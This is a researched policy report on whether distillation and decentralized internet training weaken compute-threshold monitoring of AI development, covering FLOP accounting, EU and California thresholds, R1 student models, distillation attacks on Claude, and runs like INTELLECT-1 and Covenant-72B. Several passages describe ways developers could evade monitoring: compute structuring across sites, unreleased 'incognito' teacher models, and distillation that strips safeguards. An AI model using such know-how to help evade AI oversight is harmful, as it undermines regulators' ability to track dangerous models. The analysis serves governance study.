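# Whether distillation and decentralized training undermine compute-based monitoring of AI development

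## What compute-based monitoring measures and what it assumes

Compute-based monitoring is a way of overseeing the development of artificial intelligence by tracking the computing power, or "compute", it uses. Companies train large AI models by running enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialized chips. A government that can see the chips or count the calculations learns something about what a company is building before anyone uses the product. Monitors need to find the hardware used for training, count the calculations in a training run, and infer from the count which models deserve a closer look.

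Two techniques have raised doubts about whether compute-based monitoring can keep working. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing, usually larger one, and can produce a capable model with a small training run. Multi-site training spreads the training of one model across distant sites, instead of using a single large cluster of AI chips joined by fast links. It is usually called distributed training when one organization coordinates the sites, and decentralized training when many independent participants work together over the ordinary internet. How much either technique undermines monitoring depends on what the monitoring measures.

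### Counting a training run

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that AI chips handle. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

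The total compute a chip performs is its speed multiplied by the time it runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates this for an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Multiplying one chip's total by the number of chips gives an upper limit for the whole training run, since no chip keeps up its top speed throughout.

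The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments of the training text). For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, but legal thresholds sit a factor of ten apart, so an error of a few per cent seldom matters.

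DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example because it has a complication. The model contains 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those active parameters do arithmetic. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

There is less agreement about which stages of training to count. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a large amount of general data, then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and almost never more than 14%, and counting it would require a new total each time a downstream developer fine-tuned the model. Those percentages date from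 2024, before leading developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the small size of the additions is now a weaker reason to exclude them. Even then, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that refinements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Training a large model requires advanced chips, which are scarce, expensive physical objects. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are almost free to copy, and copying them leaves little trace. These differences are much of why monitoring compute appeals to regulators, who would otherwise have to judge software that may exist only on a company's own machines.

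Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, add several practical advantages. A developer can calculate a run's compute in advance, because it has to plan the model's size and the amount of data anyway. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without looking at the customer's model or data. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold at that level would not cover universities or most start-ups.

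Monitoring compute is useful only if compute is related to what models can do. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs. As compute increases, a model's "loss" (the error in its predictions) falls in a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can also do more damage, through misuse or through failures where people rely on them.

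Each step in that chain is imprecise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The smaller versions got almost nothing right, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link between capability and risk is even less precise, since risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well prepared their targets are. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve only as an initial filter. Developers of a model above the threshold would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a full risk assessment, and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out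 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

Some critics doubt that compute works even as a rough filter. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that better indicators, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, are too slow and costly to apply to every model and mostly come after training, which is later than a regulator would like. Their reply is persuasive about false alarms, because later testing can clear a harmless model. It is weaker on missed dangers, because a dangerous model under the threshold never reaches the testing stage.

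Heim and Koessler think it is hard for a developer to deliberately stay under a compute threshold and still build a model with the capability that worries the regulator. With a given model architecture and training algorithm, less compute produces a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could arrange for a low score without making the model less capable. This reasoning depends on the architecture and algorithm staying fixed. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods lower the compute a capability requires, but they regard this as gradual progress that regulators can follow by updating the threshold.

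Even gradual algorithmic progress adds up quickly. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model originally trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold now in law.

### The thresholds in force in December 2026

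The lowest threshold is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A recital of the Act includes in this total the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal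 requests, which the Commission's AI Office sent to developers on 24 August.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, in the copy archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The law also covers developers who have started a run and intend to pass that figure, so it can apply before the run reaches it. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same 10^26 figure, but neither applies until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright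 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The United States has no federal threshold of this kind in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10^26 operations. A separate provision required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, regardless of their use. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, which also ended the cluster rule. SB 53 has no equivalent to that rule; its duties apply to models and their developers. Stanton (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had "largely stalled".

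Proposals now under discussion would rely more heavily on monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading developer, called for laws that would limit how fast AI systems build their successors and govern the pace of frontier development generally. An authority could hardly enforce a pace without knowing which large training runs are under way.

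DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of California's 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above the EU threshold and two above California's as of April 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above the lower threshold (range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). A regulator with limited staff might want to raise the threshold in response, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, and found that it would consistently cover 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the workload steady, but models well behind the frontier would no longer be covered, even as they grew more capable. California's Department of Technology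 must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and must by law consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### What a large run looks like from outside

How much an outsider could verify depends on how big these runs are physically. Take the H100, the Nvidia chip on which companies trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and assume:

- 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip, about 40% of its top speed in the number format common in training;
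- a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds;
- 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per chip, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling.

Each chip then contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 29,000 chips and about 40 megawatts, the average electricity use of about 33,000 American homes. Such a site has a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, and its owner has placed a chip order large enough for the supplier to remember. Renting the chips at Heim and Koessler's assumed price of $1.80 an hour would cost $125 million. Their own figure of $70 million implies chips that work nearly twice as fast as assumed here, so the estimate of 29,000 is probably accurate only to within a factor of two.

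A 10^25 FLOP training run would need a tenth as many chips and a tenth as much power, or 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts. Many ordinary commercial data centres draw more than that for web hosting and office software. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 950 chips on the same assumptions. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run would draw less power on them.

The EU's threshold covers training runs that an inspector would struggle to spot from the street or in a satellite image, even if the developer used a single building and did not try to hide. Monitoring at that level relies on developers' declarations and on the records of chip sellers and cloud companies. Physical detection becomes realistic around California's threshold and gets easier above it.

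### Which task each technique strains

Multi-site training mainly makes the hardware harder to detect. If the 10^26 run above were spread evenly over ten sites, each site would look like it was hosting a 10^25 run. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, which used to rule this out over long distances, but low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. The developer still knows N and D, so it can calculate 6ND as before, wherever the chips are. Outsiders would find the figure harder to confirm, because a cloud company that hosts one site sees only its own part of the work. This limited view would also help anyone who practised compute structuring, which is the deliberate splitting of hardware or workloads into pieces that each stay below a reporting threshold.

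Distillation does not change where the hardware is, though a small training run is harder to find. It complicates counting compute, because someone has to decide whether the compute used to train the older "teacher" model belongs in the total for the new "student". Most of all, it weakens the inference from compute to capability. Heim and Koessler's case against evasion assumed a fixed training algorithm, but distillation is a different way of training, in which part of the student's ability comes from a run that someone else may have paid for. New York's law, as first signed in December 2025, addressed distillation. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it applied to models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and to any model distilled from one of those at a cost of more than $5 million.

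## How distillation produces capable models with little training compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Developers can train a second model to imitate the first using either the probabilities or the generated text. The probabilities provide more information per token, but the text is available even from models whose owners keep everything else secret.

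### Copying probabilities and copying text

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out the classic method in 2015. Teacher and student read the same text, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token, which hides its view of the others, so the developer first divides the scores by a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

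Here z_i is the teacher's score for token i and p_i the resulting probability. The student's probabilities, q_i, come from its own scores by the same formula. Suppose the teacher scores three tokens at 5, 3 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At T = 2 they are 69%, 25% and 6%, so the student gets a clearer signal about which wrong answers were nearly right. Training then minimises

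L = (1 − a) × CE + a × T² × KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match exactly. The weight a balances the two terms, and T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using about 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind.

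This method requires the teacher's weights or a service that discloses its probabilities. A developer without either can instead collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tune the student on them as if people had written them, so only the CE term remains. Sebastian Raschka's newsletter Ahead of AI calls this "not distillation in the traditional sense", and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point, but companies and governments now call both methods distillation.

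### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then used R1 as a teacher. Researchers assembled about 800,000 samples, including about 600,000 of worked reasoning with the wrong answers removed. They used these samples to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The students learned only from this text and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

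The researchers also ran a useful control. They took the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, without a teacher. Scores are percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
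|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The distilled model won on every test. A sample averaged about 5,400 tokens, so the whole set came to 4.3 billion, and the researchers went through it two or three times. With three passes, the 6ND rule gives the compute that distillation added:

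6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is one four-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 72 H100s could do that much computation in a day, and renting them would cost about $3,000.

The figure leaves out most of the compute behind the student, which was built on a pretrained model. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which puts the 32B base at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation added a small amount of compute to this base, which Alibaba had released for free. Even so, none of the models involved crossed the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was below it, and Epoch AI estimates R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The teacher, the student's base and the distillation run together come to about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

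### How much of the teacher a student keeps

Smaller R1 students are less capable, and the drop is larger in science than in mathematics. The 32B student scores 94.3 on MATH-500 and 62.1 on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, while the 1.5B student scores 83.9 and 33.8. The 1.5B student still beat GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, at competition mathematics (28.9 against 9.3), but it scored lower than GPT-4o in science and programming.

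Epoch AI tried to turn such results into compute savings. To match the R1 students on GPQA Diamond without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute. On mathematics the factor runs to multiple orders of magnitude. (Epoch AI classes these students as probability-matched, though DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning on samples only.) Across broad sets of tests the evidence is thinner:

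- Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so six is an upper bound on what distillation contributed.
- Human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse where a task needs a lot of factual recall.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Epoch would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same range of skills.

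A several-fold error is a problem for regulators, but a limited one, because it is smaller than the gap between the EU's and California's compute thresholds. The savings on a single skill are more worrying because some of the abilities that regulators fear, such as help with one kind of cyberattack, may be closer to a single skill than to general competence.

Small models have kept improving. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research institute RAND, collected leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri attributes the trend to several compression techniques together, so distillation's share is unknown. Size is also only a rough guide to training compute, because a developer can use more compute on a small model by training it on far more text. The best average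 on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the trend mostly shows that models with middling scores are getting smaller.

### Copies of closed models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The company objected to rivals distilling its models in breach of its terms, and warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons.

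Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax's share, at least 10 million exchanges, could have yielded 100 billion tokens, more than twenty times the size of the R1 students' training set. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters for one pass over that much text takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU's threshold, which a regulator tracking only total compute would hardly notice.

The accusations grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, reports that Anthropic named campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. OpenAI also announced that it was blocking such access, according to the Japanese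 news report *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表* (春夏冬, 2026).

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 on, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that DeepSeek used such data for both R1 and V3. They also recommended countermeasures for American companies to take. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

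Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges measures how much text a company took rather than how much its model gained from it. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but Epoch AI thinks it only narrows a tenfold compute gap, because a developer still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't have done if copying were enough.

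Anthropic used activity on its own service to identify who was behind the campaigns, and measuring the student models' training compute would have added little. The owner of a closed model can also withhold its best work. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a distillation case.

### Whose compute counts

Suppose a regulator asks how much compute went into the 32B student of R1. The answer depends on which of these the regulator includes:

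| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The distillation run | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Generating the samples the student trained on | 3 × 10^20, plus rejected answers |
| The student's base model | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 |

The EU's recital on synthetic data also includes the compute in the second row, which is the smallest here but matters more for other models. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text written by other models, and generating that text took about 25% of its pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the AI Act does not address the teacher's own training.

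The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that would count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches of a project. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the rules exempt. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including training a teacher model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million excluded the R1 model that helped train it. DeepSeek has since put the cost of turning the V3 base into R1 at $294,000, so the omission may have been smaller than they assumed.

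Casper and colleagues make one large exception, for models and data that a developer gets free from others. They argue that nobody can reliably trace the compute behind every download, and that anyone can use an open model anyway. A developer would still have to count its own recent releases, so it could not exclude the compute used to train a half-finished model by publishing it first. For the R1 student, DeepSeek would have to count its own teacher and report about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while another developer who downloaded R1 and Qwen and did the same work would report about 3 × 10^21. The two students would be equally capable, although the figures may fairly measure each developer's effort.

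Pistillo and Villalobos propose two changes to the rules, both based on capability. The first would cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, whether or not the teacher was ever on the market. The second would lower the threshold for distilled models by the same factor that distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would make the EU threshold 10^24 FLOP for these models. Their examples show savings of 2.5-fold to 50-fold, and several compare only model sizes, so tenfold is a cautious allowance. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that it is somewhat high for broad ability.

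The teacher rule would have missed the R1 students because R1 was under 10^25. It would cover them only if regulators could show that R1 had learned from a larger American model, as the three agencies allege. Text carries no record of which model wrote it. Analysts have tried to infer a model's teacher from the words and phrases the model overuses, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves. The lower threshold would cover the 32B student if the base model's compute counts, which puts the student at 3.5 × 10^24. If only the distillation run counts, the student falls below the threshold by a factor of 400.

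Pistillo and Villalobos considered the extra work manageable, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. They also noted that distillation requires few enough resources for that to change. For example, six people built Orca, a student of OpenAI's models. Regulators can lower compute thresholds only so far, however. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning campaigns with models under 30 billion parameters and found that ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, could run any of them. Common business and research workloads, such as predicting protein structures, needed more compute. Those figures are for running models rather than training them, but a compute limit low enough to stop such campaigns would restrict ordinary users first.

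A cost threshold has some appeal for closed teacher models, because a customer who buys their answers may not know how much compute produced them but does know what they cost. Casper and colleagues want separate cost and compute thresholds partly for this reason. But the $5 million floor in New York's original law would have been far too high to cover the R1 student, whose training run cost about $3,000.

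Even a complete count of training compute would combine FLOP that contribute unequally to capability. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers raise three issues with compute metrics. The first is uncounted work such as distillation. The second is that some FLOP improve capability more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base, after extra training that likely took less than a tenth of the base model's compute. The third is that tools such as web search and coding environments make a finished model more capable without further training. Both groups suggest better metrics, more testing, and rules that attach to applications or whole organisations. Rules for organisations would resolve the case where one company owns both teacher and student, but would not help when the student's maker has never dealt with the teacher's.

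### Whether a visible teacher is enough

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that if every student model needs a teacher, and strong teachers need large training runs, then monitors see each new level of ability when it first appears. In support of this, DeepSeek's researchers concluded from their own experiments that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers likewise expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute. A regulator who watches those runs can test the first model to reach a new level of ability and gets some warning before copies spread.

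However, the duties apply only to that first model. If tests reveal a dangerous ability, the authorities can require its developer to add safeguards, but the requirement does not cover a student model below the threshold.

The reply also depends on someone monitoring the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large "incognito" model, never releases it, and sells only a distilled version. A developer could do this without bad intent. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one, Behemoth, and later reportedly considered abandoning Behemoth's open release. Whether regulators would learn of such a teacher depends on how well they check unreleased models.

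A student does not always remain behind its teacher. In a related technique called kickstarting, tested on reinforcement-learning agents, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, then beat that agent's final performance by 42%. DeepSeek's researchers expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve their students too. A developer could therefore start from a distilled model and reach a new level of some skill with a final training run much smaller than the teacher's.

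Distillation is hardest to detect when the teacher's weights are public. The owner of a closed model can watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer. But DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. A developer can therefore run R1 privately, leaving no query log for anyone to examine, and train a student model to match its output probabilities as well as its text.

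## Training over the internet, from DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Unlike distillation, which shrinks the training run, decentralized training spreads the run's hardware across many locations. Slow connections between those locations had made this impractical for language models, but researchers have largely worked around the problem since 2023. The main limit now is how many chips the organizers of a run can attract.

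### The bandwidth obstacle

When several groups of chips train one model in the ordinary way, each group holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After every step the groups exchange and average their updates, which contain one number for each parameter, so that the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre this is quick. A typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the largest model that such a connection could synchronize in ten minutes:

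(60 × 10^6 bits per second × 600 seconds) / (2 × 32 bits) ≈ 6 × 10^8 parameters

Each number takes 32 bits and must be sent out and back, which is why there is a factor of 2. One exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training DeepSeek-V3 involved roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

### Fewer exchanges, or smaller ones

DiLoCo, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", makes exchanges rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle that the sites repeat until training ends:

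1. Every site starts from the same shared model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θ_i, from the shared ones. The difference is the total change it made over those H steps.
4. The k sites average their differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ_i (θ − θ_i).
5. An "outer" update applies Δ to the shared model, and every site receives the result. This update has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.

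Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with eight workers and 500 local steps on a model of 150 million parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), from the start-up Prime Intellect, extended the method to 1.1 billion.

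Nous Research, another start-up, took the other route in 2024 with DisTrO ("distributed training over-the-internet") and DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), the optimizer behind it. With DeMo, the sites still communicate at every step, but they send only a small part of each update. Each site sends large changes immediately and adds up small ones until they are big enough to send, so small, steady changes to a parameter are delayed rather than lost. Developers can also round the numbers they send to fewer bits. Later runs have combined these methods.

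### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first large test. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) reports that 30 providers supplied servers on three continents, with up to 14 servers of eight H100s training at once. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent one to seven minutes synchronizing. Synchronizing only every 100 steps and using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones together cut communication 400-fold. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the servers were on different continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

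INTELLECT-1 was weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023 with about 40% more training compute, scored 41.7%. Epoch AI attributes only a little of this weakness to the decentralized training methods, because it rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of the same period with similar training compute. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model specializes in programming.

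For monitoring, the number of chips matters more than how widely they are spread. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 112 chips draw about 160 kilowatts and could finish the INTELLECT-1 run in 16 days. A monitor looking for large sites would have missed the run even if all the servers had been in one room.

Prime Intellect next tried reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better. Much of the work is generating answers, and the machines doing this need only a recent copy of the model and send back text. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 participating machines, or nodes, helped refine QwQ-32B, an existing open model. The machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. INTELLECT-3 was a larger run of the same kind. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs, but Prime Intellect went back to a central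 cluster for it, despite already having working decentralized software.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Up to 20 participants, or "peers", contributed to each round, and every peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H100.

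Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined the two routes. Each peer trained alone for 30 steps, in a window of 20 minutes. It then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position:

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

In the Covenant-72B training run, peers compressed each update 146-fold and sent one only after every 30 local steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Each peer kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update. Synchronization took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

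Prime Intellect had chosen its contributors, but Covenant AI let anyone with the hardware join, so it needed a way to deal with cheats. A validator program measured the model's error on a sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update, and selected the updates that reduced the error. It also marked down contributors whose updates showed no sign of training on their assigned data. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, handled the coordination. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

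Open participation had limits. Cruz, who works on a rival project, writes in *Orion-100B* that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent and complains that almost nobody can join on those terms. The peers also passed all their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and registered on a public blockchain. Although there was no single building to inspect, a monitor could have sought information from several sources, including Cloudflare and the blockchain.

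Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model against others under the same conditions. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
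| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and used a little over half the compute. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, a developer in March 2026 should have been able to match Llama 2 with about a twelfth of its compute. Training over the internet accounts for at most part of that difference, since Covenant AI used a conventional design. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026 and points out that it used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. K2 is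 a fairer comparison because its size and compute are similar, and its results are close to Covenant-72B's.

Nous Research trained Consilience with DeMo, using almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but it did worse on every test. Lidin and colleagues used a checkpoint from the first run of an unfinished project, so the result may be weak evidence about DeMo. A regulator who used compute to judge which model was more capable would still have picked the wrong one.

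### Larger plans since March 2026

As of December 2026, Covenant-72B still appears to have used more training compute than any other completed run over the internet. Several projects have surpassed it in other ways.

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026 on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. DiLoCo requires every site to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out such cards for large models. Pluralis instead divided the model into seven stages, so that each machine held a few layers and passed its results to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the run used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days, half of INTELLECT-1's total, at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. They present the method as a way to train models that no single party holds in full. In this run, though, Pluralis operated the first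 and last stages alone, had its own machines in every other stage, and decided which newcomers to admit.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Cruz stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B's. It used 48 chips in five American data centres to demonstrate that a model of that size can be split across data centres over the internet.

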